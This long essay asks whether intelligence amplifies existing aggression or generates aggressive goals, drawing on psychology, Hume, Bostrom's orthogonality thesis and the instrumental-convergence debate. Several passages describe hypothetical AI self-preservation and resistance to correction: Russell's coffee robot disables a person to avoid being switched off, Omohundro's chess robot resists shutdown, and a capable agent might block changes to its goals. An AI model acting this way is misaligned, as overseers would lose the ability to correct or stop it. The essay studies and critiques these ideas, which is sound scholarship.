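# Does Intelligence Amplify Aggression or Generate Aggressive Goals?

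## What is the question, and what would each answer predict?

Philosophers, psychologists, biologists, historians and, more recently, AI researchers have asked how intelligence bears on violence, and there are two competing answers. The first is that intelligence is a tool that makes an agent better at getting what it already wants, so a cruel agent becomes more effectively cruel and a kind one more effectively kind. The second is that intelligence can itself lead to aggression, either because a good enough reasoner comes to want power over others or because it works out that force would help with almost anything else it wants. Whichever answer is right has to fit with the finding that more intelligent people are, on average, somewhat less violent.

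People who think about advanced AI disagree about whether intelligence only serves goals that come from elsewhere or produces aggressive goals itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun hold the first view. If they are right, the danger of a very capable system comes from the goals people give it and how they use it. If intelligence does produce aggressive goals, a system with a harmless task could become dangerous just by becoming more capable.

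### Intelligence, aggression and violence

Intelligence has no standard definition. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and distilled them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces that idea to AIXI, Hutter's mathematical framework for a rational agent from 2000, and describes later definitions that take the same approach. In everyday terms, intelligence is the ability to find effective means to a wide range of goals. Psychologists usually measure it in people with IQ tests, scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

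The choice of definition matters because it can build in an answer. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone defines intelligence partly as the capacity to inhibit an instinctive adjustment. On that definition, a man who lashes out at every insult is unintelligent by stipulation, and a study that found intelligent people to be less violent would only restate its own premise. Another psychologist in the collection, C. L. Burt, wanted a quality that was "intellectual and not emotional or moral", which leaves the question open. The definition in terms of means and goals also leaves it open. A critic could object that this definition tilts the other way by placing goals outside intelligence from the start, but intelligence could still cause new goals, just as people who become good swimmers may come to love swimming.

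Most researchers define aggression as behaviour intended to harm another who wishes to avoid the harm. Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, a teaching text for psychology students, explains that this excludes a dentist's painful injection, which is meant to help, and a salesman's pushiness, which is not meant to injure his customers. Violence is the physical form of aggression, and *Anger, Aggression, and Violence*, from the International Society for Research on Aggression (ISRA), reserves the word for acts intended to kill or seriously injure. Anger is an emotion, and ISRA gives the example of Martin Luther King and Gandhi, who channelled theirs into reform. That is a good reason to distinguish a drive (a standing motive such as anger, fear, status-seeking or care for kin) from the behaviour that may or may not follow from it.

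Researchers commonly sort aggression by its motive. Reactive aggression is an impulsive response to provocation, threat or frustration, as when a driver who has been cut off jumps out at the next red light and throws a punch. Proactive aggression is planned and done to get something, as when a mugger picks a quiet street, waits for someone on their own and takes their phone. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* describes the reactive kind as hot-blooded and the proactive kind as cold-blooded, and treats them as separate dimensions, so one person can be high on both. According to *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders*, researchers dispute a strict division into two types, and *Measuring proactive-instrumental aggression in adolescents and young adults* notes that the two forms rarely occur independently. A single act can combine them, as when a man broods for a week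 over an insult and then ambushes the person who insulted him.

The distinction still matters because intelligence probably relates differently to the two forms. Executive function, the mental control people use to plan, hold back impulses and keep to a goal, overlaps with intelligence but is not the same thing. *Cardiac Autonomic Function and Psychological Characteristics of Heterosexual Female Perpetrators* links reactive aggression to impaired executive function and proactive aggression to ordinary executive function. *The longitudinal relationship between executive dysfunction and reactive and proactive aggression*, a study of adolescents, found that impulsivity predicted reactive aggression more strongly than proactive aggression. People who think before they act should therefore commit fewer impulsive assaults, but there is less reason to expect them to plan fewer robberies.

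In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, the anthropologist Wrangham (2017) finds a similar mixture in the whole species, with humans less prone to reactive aggression than chimpanzees and more prone to proactive aggression than many primates. *Honor in the Wild*, drawing on his work, connects both tendencies to the evolution of self-control, which allowed people to hold back when provoked and also to join together to execute a bully.

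A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach another goal. Someone may play the piano because she loves playing, and file her tax return only to stay out of trouble. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) uses the tax return example in *The Superintelligent Will* to make the point that an agent can have an instrumental goal without feeling any urge to pursue it. Harm can be either kind of goal. A bully who enjoys humiliating a classmate wants the humiliation itself, whereas a mugger who threatens someone for a phone would skip the threat if the owner handed it over unasked. A rough test of whether harm is a final goal is whether the agent would still cause it if it could get everything else it wanted without doing so.

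### The views

The amplifier view holds that intelligence strengthens the effect of an agent's existing drives but adds no aggressive goals. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay against fears of an AI takeover, compares intelligence to horns and claws, which may help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. On this view, intelligence helps friendly drives as much as hostile ones. The essay suggests that if humans had evolved from elephants, we might think of intelligence mainly as an aid to cooperation.

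The generator view holds that intelligence is itself a source of aggressive goals. In its strong form, these are final goals, so a mind that becomes intelligent enough comes to want domination or destruction for its own sake, whatever it wanted before. In its weak form, they are instrumental goals, adopted as a means to something else the mind wants. Bostrom accepts only the weak form. He denies that high intelligence brings any particular final goal with it, but argues that an agent with almost any final goal, even one as harmless as calculating the decimals of pi, would often have reason to gather resources and remove threats, and that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise such reasons.

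Intelligence could also lower aggression, through a restraint effect. A more intelligent person might foresee that a punch could lead to a court case, have more self-control, or have better ways of getting the same thing. According to Noba, toddlers often hit to get what they want, and as they grow they learn to inhibit the impulse and negotiate instead. This illustrates how the effect might work, but it doesn't prove that intelligence is the cause, because growing up changes much else too.

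### One equation for all of them

All of these claims fit into a single equation:

aggression = a·D + b·I + c·(D × I)

D is hostile drive, with zero meaning none, and I is intelligence. Researchers would estimate the numbers a, b and c from data. When D is zero, only b·I remains, so b is the effect of intelligence on an agent with no hostile drive. The number c measures how much drive and intelligence strengthen each other's effect on aggression. One extra unit of intelligence changes aggression by b + c·D, so the effect of greater intelligence can depend on how hostile a person already is.

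On the generator view, b is above zero, even in an agent whose D is zero. On the amplifier view, c is above zero and b is near zero. If intelligence restrains aggression, b or c is negative. The table shows these predictions with invented numbers for two agents whose intelligence rises from 1 to 3 while a stays at 2.

| | Coefficients | Aggression with no hostile drive (D = 0) | Aggression with strong hostile drive (D = 4) |
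|---|---|---|---|
| Generator view | b = 1, c = 0 | rises from 1 to 3 | rises from 9 to 11 |
| Amplifier view | b = 0, c = 1 | stays at 0 | rises from 12 to 20 |
| Restraint effect | b = 0, c = −0.5 | stays at 0 | falls from 6 to 2 |

Both the generator and amplifier views predict that a hostile agent gets worse as it becomes more intelligent, so it is hard to distinguish the two views using evidence about hostile people alone. Looking at a peaceful agent can distinguish them, because only the generator view predicts that greater intelligence would make it aggressive.

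The strong and weak forms of the generator view both predict a positive b, so they can be told apart only by comparing b across circumstances. On the strong form, an agent wants harm for its own sake and will do it even where it gains nothing. If the agent wants harm only as a means, as the weak form holds, it will attack only where it gains something by it, so b should shrink towards zero when there is nothing to fight over or when a bargain would get the same result with less effort or risk.

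Much also depends on what counts as hostile drive. A robber may bear his victims no ill will and only want money. If D covers only the wish to hurt or dominate, his D is zero, and a robbery he would not have thought of without his cleverness supports the weak generator view. If D covers any desire that can bring him into conflict with others, including greed, the same robbery supports the amplifier view. Some of the disagreement between the two camps comes only from defining D differently. The narrow definition seems more useful, because almost any desire can bring an agent into conflict with somebody, so under the broad one D would hardly ever be zero.

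The amplifier view predicts that more intelligent people will be less violent on average. Most people want things that violence would spoil, such as a job, a marriage or a life outside prison. If intelligence makes people better at pursuing their aims, it also makes them better at protecting these, so b should be negative across a population that mostly has such aims. The view predicts a near-zero b in the pure case, where an agent has nothing peaceful to lose.

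Suppose that nine people in ten have a hostile drive of 1, the other one has a drive of 4, b is −1 and c is 0.5. An extra unit of intelligence then changes aggression by −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 in each of the nine and by −1 + 2 = +1 in the other one, for an average change of −0.35. More intelligent people in this population are less aggressive on average, even though intelligence makes the most hostile tenth more aggressive.

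This flexibility would let a defender of the amplifier view explain away any disappointing average by pointing to peaceful aims, but the view can still be tested through c. As hostility rises, the effect of intelligence on aggression should increase. If it stays flat or decreases, that would count against the amplifier view.

### How often, and how much harm

"More aggressive" can mean that an agent attacks more often or that each of its attacks does more harm. Suppose that in one year a man commits ten impulsive assaults, each doing 1 unit of harm, and a woman commits one planned attack that does 100 units. He attacks ten times as often, but she does ten times as much total harm.

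Real cases also show a difference between how often people are aggressive and how much harm they do. Noba reports that about a quarter of toddlers' interactions in free play are aggressive, a higher rate than in any street gang, but toddlers have no weapons and do little damage. Among heterosexual couples, women are slightly more likely than men to use physical aggression, while men who use it are more likely to cause serious injury or death. A simple count of incidents would give equal weight to a scratch that heals within days and to shortened telomeres (the protective ends of chromosomes), a known result of child abuse that *On Defining Violence, and Why It Matters* considers far more serious.

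So we need to estimate the equation twice, once for the number of attacks and once for the harm of each, because intelligence may push the two in opposite directions. If a gain in intelligence halved the number of attacks and tripled the harm of each, total harm would rise by half. Intelligence would then restrain aggression by making attacks rarer and amplify it by making each one more harmful. Much of the evidence on people measures only one of these effects. For example, the questionnaire item "I get into fights a little more than the average person" measures frequency, and would miss someone who had planned a single massacre.

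### Correlation, moderation and confounding

A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Height and weight have a positive correlation because taller people tend to be heavier. A correlation of zero means the two things have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of −0.2 accounts for 4 per cent. A link of that size can be real even though many clever people are violent and many less clever people are gentle.

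Moderation, which c measures, means that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. For example, Noba reports that provocation increases aggression more when people are drunk, and that alcohol may have a negligible effect without provocation. If D is provocation and I is alcohol, then c is positive and b is near zero, so alcohol is an amplifier as the equation defines it.

Alcohol amplifies aggression by disrupting executive function, which Noba compares to cutting a car's brake line rather than pressing the accelerator. If weakening people's capacity to plan and hold back makes them more aggressive under provocation, strengthening it should make them less so. That would suggest intelligence restrains aggression, at least the reactive kind, rather than amplifying it as alcohol does.

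Readers of a moderation study need to check what zero means on its hostility scale, because b in the equation is the effect of intelligence when hostile drive is zero. Hostility questionnaires seldom have a true zero, and researchers often shift the scale so that zero stands for the average person. The b they report is then the original b plus c times the average drive. If b is 0, c is 1 and the average drive is 2, they will report a b of 2, and intelligence will appear to generate aggressive goals when it only amplifies existing hostility.

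Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both of the things being studied. Suppose childhood poverty lowers test scores and separately makes violence more likely. Test scores and violence would then correlate negatively even if intelligence had no effect on violence. Researchers try to deal with this by comparing people from similar backgrounds, but they can control for too much. If low ability leads to a bad job and the bad job leads to fights, comparing only people with the same job removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. An experiment avoids confounding by assigning people to groups at random. Psychologists can randomly assign people to drink alcohol or something else, but they cannot randomly assign IQ, so most of the evidence on people comes from comparisons that may still be confounded.

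## Can reasoning by itself create a wish to harm?

The strong form of the generator view holds that intelligence creates a wish to harm for its own sake. No experiment on people can test this directly, because researchers cannot assign IQ at random. Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reasoning alone cannot make anyone want anything. If he was right, it cannot make anyone want to harm another person, which would settle the question without any data.

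### Hume's argument

Hume was attacking a long tradition. Mattey, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a guide to the section that shares its title, traces back to Plato and the Stoics the idea that reason and passion fight for control of the mind and that reason deserves to win. By "passion" Hume meant any desire or emotion, including a calm one. His argument has five steps:

1. Reasoning does two things. It works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and it works out causes and effects from experience.
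2. Mathematics alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts.
3. Knowing that one thing causes another moves people only if they already care about one of the two.
4. So reasoning alone cannot give anyone a motive.
5. Reasoning alone cannot hold anyone back either, because only a contrary desire can stop a desire.

Someone who learns which mushrooms are deadly can use that knowledge to poison a rival or to keep his children safe. What he does with it depends on what he wants.

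Hume also argued that anger cannot be false because, unlike a belief, it does not describe the world. He held that a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a mistaken belief or when the person chooses means that will not work. On his account, neither cruelty nor kindness is more reasonable than the other. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort. The second example shows that he was not making a point about selfishness, although people often cite the first as if he were.

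Hume wrote that an injured man often wants his enemy to suffer regardless of any advantage to himself, which makes the harm a final goal. But he counted resentment as an instinct, like benevolence and the love of life, rather than a product of reasoning. Planned violence can look like the work of reason, he thought, because some desires are calm. People mistake these for reasoning because the two feel alike. A man who spends a month quietly plotting revenge is acting on resentment just as much as one who throws a punch. Self-control, on this view, is a calm desire overcoming a violent one. When someone walks away from a fight, thinking has helped only by bringing to mind something else he wants, such as staying out of prison.

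The argument that reasoning alone cannot create a wish to harm assumes that reasoning only discovers facts and relations, which some philosophers reject. Even if that assumption is right, reasoning combined with a harmless desire might still produce a wish to harm. Hume noted that people who want something come to want whatever they believe causes it. He thought these further wishes disappear as soon as the person discovers that the belief was mistaken, as a longing for a fruit disappears when someone learns that it tastes bad. If some of these wishes outlast the beliefs that produced them, reasoning can help create new final goals.

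### Why intelligence and dominance go together in people

In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, Pinker treats goals as separate from intelligence and attributes the human desire to dominate to evolution. Humans got their intelligence through natural selection, which is a competition, so it came with a desire to beat rivals and pile up resources. A designed mind could have quite different goals. Pinker's example is the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he had already accused people who fear an AI takeover of projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence.

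LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in 2019, in the Scientific American essay that compares intelligence to horns. Among our primate ancestors, they argue, intelligence helped individuals gain rank, and rank helped them reproduce, so people now find it hard to imagine one without the other. But female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. The sexes presumably do not differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the difference in fighting, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. Examples from a couple of species cast doubt on a law that intelligence always brings a desire to dominate, though they cannot establish that testosterone is responsible.

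The evolutionary argument is weaker evidence that nothing else could link intelligence and aggression. *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* adds that developers optimise these systems to predict text and follow instructions, not to survive on their own. But natural selection is only one way to acquire a motive. A child who grows up in a feuding family can learn whom to hate, and a system that learns from human writing might pick up human motives.

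An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objects that Pinker is arguing against the fear of an evil or alpha-male machine, which serious AI experts do not share. That objection seems right. Pinker's argument is good against the strong generator view, but it does not address the weak form, which holds that a machine with no desire for power might still find force useful.

### The orthogonality thesis

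Bostrom turned the separation of intelligence and goals into a general claim about minds, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He calls the two orthogonal because they can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

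Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate people on their own. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become highly intelligent without ever forming them. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a future Tuesday, and thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether he is, since the man could still be brilliant at planning.

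The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that nearly any combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that a given combination would not necessarily be easy to build. The thesis therefore rules out any law that sufficiently intelligent minds must become cruel, or that they must become kind. We can't infer from it how common cruel or kind minds will be. Adults of almost any height can have almost any weight, even though the two are correlated. Similarly, orthogonality is compatible with a b that is positive, negative or zero across the minds that actually exist.

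Judging which goals are likely requires looking at how minds come about. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who accepts that a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) could care about nothing but paperclips, but is more interested in the values a system is likely to have if it learns from human writing. *Arguing orthogonality published form* goes beyond logical possibility and argues that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they can build one with any of an extremely broad range of goals. This is still a claim about what people could build, and they may only ever build AIs with a small part of that range of goals.

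In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung offers some practical evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a score that its developers choose. Developers can train systems to do well on almost any score, including a pointless one. Some video-game systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. So in practice, at least in games, a system's skill does not determine its goal. Dung leaves open whether people could train a mind with wide-ranging abilities on any score. If broad ability developed only from certain goals, such as curiosity, the orthogonality thesis would be a poor guide to real minds even if it were true in principle.

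### Can thinking change what someone wants?

So far the argument has treated final goals as fixed, but people's goals change all the time. Habit can turn a means into an end, abstract ideas can give people new things to hate or be loyal to, and reflection can lead them to revise their values.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then stop depending on it. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A mother who looks after an unwanted baby only because she fears the neighbours and the law comes to love him, and stands by him even if he becomes a criminal and drains her savings. A businessman works himself into ill health even though he knows he has long had enough money, whereas Hume thought a borrowed wish would end once the person saw that it no longer served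 its original purpose. By the same process, a boy who joins in beatings to stay on good terms with a gang could come to enjoy them.

The psychologist William McDougall, who traced all motives to a few instincts, objected to theories of this kind by pointing out that people walk and get dressed every day for decades without developing a passion for either. Allport replied that a skill drives people only while they are still mastering it, and that interests such as art and science last because nobody ever completes them. If so, violence that has become routine should lose its appeal, while conquest might keep it, because there is always another rival. But this reply makes the theory hard to test, since anyone can call an interest incomplete after seeing that it lasted. Some of the examples also have another possible explanation. Perhaps the businessman still gets admiration from his work, and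 always wanted it.

Intelligence does not seem to have much to do with this process, which depends on practice rather than inference. Allport found examples in rats, including some that had learned a long route to a goal and kept using it for a time even after they had learned a short one. Intelligence could still matter indirectly. Allport also reports that ability and interest go together and that people like doing what they do well, so someone with a talent for manipulating people may grow fond of it. But someone with a talent for surgery or chess may grow fond of that, and most clever people practice peaceful skills much more than violent ones. Intelligence is therefore more likely to lead to peaceful interests than violent ones in this way.

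Abstract ideas seem a more likely source of a wish to harm. Hume observed that an emotion spreads from its first object to whatever reasoning connects with it. Suppose a man's son dies in a factory accident. The father learns that the owner skipped repairs to save money, reads that competition forces every owner to do the same, and ends up hating factory owners he has never met. He could not hate them without the idea of a class of owners, just as nobody can hate a stranger for heresy without some idea of what heresy is.

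I think the amplifier view better explains the father's hatred, as long as we count a capacity for resentment as part of his hostile drive. On that view, his reasoning gave the hatred a new target but did not create it. Imagine a second father who loves his son just as much but is incapable of resentment. He could follow and accept every step of the same reasoning. He would want safer factories, and perhaps prison for negligent owners as a deterrent, but he would not want the owners to suffer for its own sake. The amplification is still serious, because a grudge against one man can become a grudge against thousands. Abstract ideas extend sympathy in the same way, as when someone gives money to famine victims on another continent.

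People also change their goals by thinking about them. Bostrom describes someone who decides to have a child and expects to love it for its own sake, although he may not like children now. People may want to become more compassionate, or notice that two of their goals conflict and give one up. In these cases, a value the person already holds guides the change. After reflection, a man who cares about both mercy and honour might give up a feud because he sees that it is cruel, or harden himself because he decides that mercy is shameful, depending on which he cares about more.

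Dung suggests that one could reserve the term "final goal" in humans for basic drives that people do not revise, such as the drives for food and oxygen. This would preserve the claim that intelligence and goals are separate, but the definition is too narrow. It excludes love of a child and devotion to a cause, which people value for their own sake and sometimes die for.

Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because if it stops wanting something it will probably stop bringing it about. But he allows for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others, who can see that it has done so, will trust it. By the same reasoning, an agent with no hostility might conclude that enemies would leave it alone if they could see that it truly wanted revenge, even at a loss to itself, and might therefore make itself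 vengeful. This is the best case I can construct for reasoning that creates an aggressive final goal, though the reasoning still starts from an ordinary desire to be safe. It also requires an agent that can rewrite its own desires and prove to others that it has done so, and people have little ability to do either.

### Does reason lead to kindness?

Moral rationalists believe that reason can discover what is right and move people to do it. If they are correct, Hume was wrong about what reasoning can do, but that would not support the generator view, because reason would lead people toward benevolence.

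The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that as people learn, their sensitivity to the moral features of a situation develops together with their sensitivity to its other features. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a highly intelligent system might acquire moral concern by default. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it, since an amoralist could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to act on them. This imaginary case establishes that understanding can exist without concern, but it cannot refute Railton's suggestion that the two usually occur together.

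Another argument, from the mathematician Olle Häggström, rests on two views about morality. Moral realism holds that there are objective moral truths, and moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. If both are true and people can know moral truths, a superintelligence would know them and want to act on them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent internalism. *The domain of orthogonality* argues on similar grounds that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph.

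Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not make the machine any less dangerous.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might make a machine kind: it might find kindness useful, develop a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these is both sufficient and likely unless designers deliberately aim for it. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises a talk in which Fox explained some of the reasoning. Fox said that kindness is useful to an agent when others can monitor, reward and punish it, but people may be unable to do any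 of these to a superintelligence. He compared this to how humans treat horses. He also pointed out that humanity could survive in only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so most complex goals would be incompatible with human welfare.

I find the point about rewards stronger than the one about atoms. Designers do not pick goals at random, so the share of possible goals that would be dangerous is weak evidence of how dangerous the actual ones will be. Cannon accepts Fox's practical conclusion that people should engineer benevolence carefully, but he objects that the animal rights movement shows concern for creatures that can offer little in return. It does, but its members are humans, who already had a capacity for sympathy, while Fox and Shulman are discussing minds that may have none.

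Their argument also counts against the strong generator view. If intelligence does not make a system love humans, there is no obvious reason it should make the system hate them. A superintelligence with an arbitrary goal would more likely be indifferent to them.

### Do the cleverest people dominate?

LeCun makes an everyday observation that seems to support this. He and Zador write in Scientific American that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. LeCun has also said that the people who hold power are not the smartest, and that political leaders often have staff who are cleverer than they are and don't want to replace them.

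LeCun's claim about seeking power proves less than it appears to, because the smartest people are rare in almost any group. If one person in a hundred is extremely intelligent, and 6 per cent of these people seek power compared with 2 per cent of everyone else, a town of 10,000 would have 6 extremely intelligent power-seekers and 198 others. The smartest people would make up only about 3 per cent of the power-seekers, despite being three times as likely as others to seek power. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare how common the desire for power is at different levels of intelligence, and LeCun and Zador don't give these figures.

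If a study found no difference in the desire to dominate between more and less intelligent people, that would be good evidence that intelligence does not create this desire, at least within the human range. The reason would be less clear. Intelligence may have no effect on the desire, or it may have an effect that clever people's better alternatives cancel out. A gifted scientist, for example, may get more from her research than she would from running a country.

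None of this would show that intelligence gives people little *ability* to dominate. If an adviser never runs for office, we don't learn how well she would have done, and her intelligence may already be helping her employer win. Differences in intelligence between people are also small compared with those between people and other animals. Humans keep tigers in zoos, although tigers are much stronger and hardly any human wants to dominate one.

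## Can a harmless goal give an intelligent agent a reason to attack?

Someone with no wish to hurt anyone may still work out that hurting someone would help them get what they want. The weak form of the generator view holds that intelligent agents will often reach this conclusion, whatever their goals. The idea goes back at least to *Leviathan* (1651), in which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three main causes of quarrel among people who live without a government. He wrote that people attack out of competition, to take what others have; out of distrust, which he called diffidence, because they fear being attacked; and for glory, when they fight over their reputation, even over a smile or a difference of opinion.

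Competition and distrust can lead people to fight even when nobody is cruel. Two families who share a well might get on for years and then fight over it in a drought. Hobbes also thought that a few aggressive people could make peaceful ones dangerous. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Their neighbours might be content with what they have but cannot survive for long on defence alone, so they have to expand too.

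### Survival and resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied similar reasoning to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that an advanced system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources unless its designers deliberately prevented this. A robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. Despite the paper's title, these are instrumental goals rather than drives, because the robot derives them from its goal of winning at chess.

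Bostrom's agent that calculates pi illustrates his instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that survival, resources and a few other things help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Agents with very different final goals may therefore behave alike. Rivals threaten both survival and resources, so an agent may have reason to disable them first. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that tries to prove a famous mathematical conjecture and turns the whole planet, including its people, into computers to help with the proof.

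Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's definition conflates two claims, that power would help with most goals and that most intelligent agents will pursue it. Thorstad, a philosopher, says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Robbing a bank takes much more disregard for others than wanting a salary does, and few people want to rule the world.

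The objection shows that an agent may have other considerations to weigh against a reason to attack. An agent that cares only about chess has none, so the risk of an attack depends heavily on whether real agents will have goals that narrow.

### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online argument that LeCun and Zador's essay started in 2019. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied by describing a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If that chance is 1 per cent and the button works perfectly, the robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time without pressing the button and every time by pressing it, so it presses the button. Russell pointed out that it needs no hatred,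 desire for power or survival instinct to do so.

LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off. He thought designers would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or to leave no way to add them later. He compared this to building cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could still attack the machine physically or build a second machine specialised in stopping the first. Zador added that killing people is risky because other people retaliate.

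If pressing the button carries a 2 per cent risk that other people will stop the robot, pressing succeeds only 98 per cent of the time and the robot leaves the person alone. It also leaves the person alone if the coffee is worth 1 to it and its goal includes a penalty above 0.01 for harming someone. Russell's robot attacks because he set both the risk and the penalty at zero. His example shows that violence doesn't require a violent motive, which was all he intended, but we can't use it to estimate how often real machines will face such a choice.

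The disagreement then moved to whether designers would remember to include safeguards. Russell said that companies give machines the wrong objective all the time, and LeCun replied that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his own point, because Facebook had first given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The example supports both of them, since Facebook made a mistake and then corrected it, but its system could not resist the correction. A more capable agent that expected people to change its goal might try to prevent them, because the change would make it less likely to achieve its current goal.

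The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio also inferred that Russell saw a flaw in the plan to build defensive machines, because they would have weapons and might have bad goals.

An intelligent machine might also have no goals of its own. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) argues that such a machine might want nothing and sit idle. An idle machine would be of little use, however, to anyone who wanted it to do something, such as fetch coffee. Boudry also argues that developers, customers and regulators currently select for friendly systems, much as breeders select for friendly dogs. He notes that airlines compete fiercely and flying has still become safer, because passengers want safety. This gives some reason to expect restraints on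 dangerous systems, though Boudry accepts that developers in a race may compromise on safety.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than built-in ones, citing orangutans, which are clever and do not dominate each other. But orangutans live mostly alone and may have little to gain from dominance. The weak generator view predicts peace where there is nothing to gain, so the example doesn't count against it.

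### How many goals favour power?

The mathematician and AI researcher Alexander Turner wrote in a *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that he often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but that the exchange was confused enough to disorient a newcomer. He had already worked on a more general version of the question with Smith and colleagues. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), they set out to prove that most goals would lead an ideal agent to keep its options open.

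The agent in this model moves between a finite number of states. A goal is a reward for each state, and the agent always acts to earn the most reward over time. Suppose a very patient robot can end up in one of four final states. In one it is off for good, and the other three are rooms it can reach only by staying on. If we assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states in every possible order, being off has the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, so the robot stays on in the other three quarters. With 99 rooms, it would stay on in 99 per cent of the orders.

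The proof takes any goal that makes switching off the best choice and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms, which makes staying on the best choice. At least as many goals must therefore favour staying on as switching off, and the proportion grows with the number of rooms. Turner and colleagues show that the result applies to Pac-Man. If the rewards are rearranged at random, most versions of the game still give a patient player a reason to avoid the ghosts, because a living Pac-Man can reach many more outcomes than a dead one.

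They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as patience increases. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose freely between two states has a power of 2/3, because the better of two draws averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

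These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent must see everything relevant and never make a mistake, and "most goals" counts every rearrangement of rewards equally. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from perfect policies to learned ones. Counting all rearrangements equally is harder to defend. It has the same weakness as Fox's point about the universe's atoms, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

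Thorstad illustrates this with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the robot's single off state with nine harmless ones, such as counting different kinds of sheep, and lets the robot move freely among them but never leave. There are now twelve final states, and a harmless one ranks first in three quarters of the possible orders. By the same reasoning as before, most goals would lead the robot to enter Dreamland and stay there. It seems more sensible to conclude that counting states reveals little about which goals a robot will have than that adding harmless states makes robots safe. Similarly, a man helping an old lady across the road is not more likely to hurt her just because there are many ways to hurt her.

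So the theorems are poor evidence of how common power-seeking will be. They do support Russell's view that a machine could avoid being switched off without having a survival instinct. But "power" in the theorems means only the ability to achieve goals, which might include saving whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when one agent's power-seeking disempowers another.

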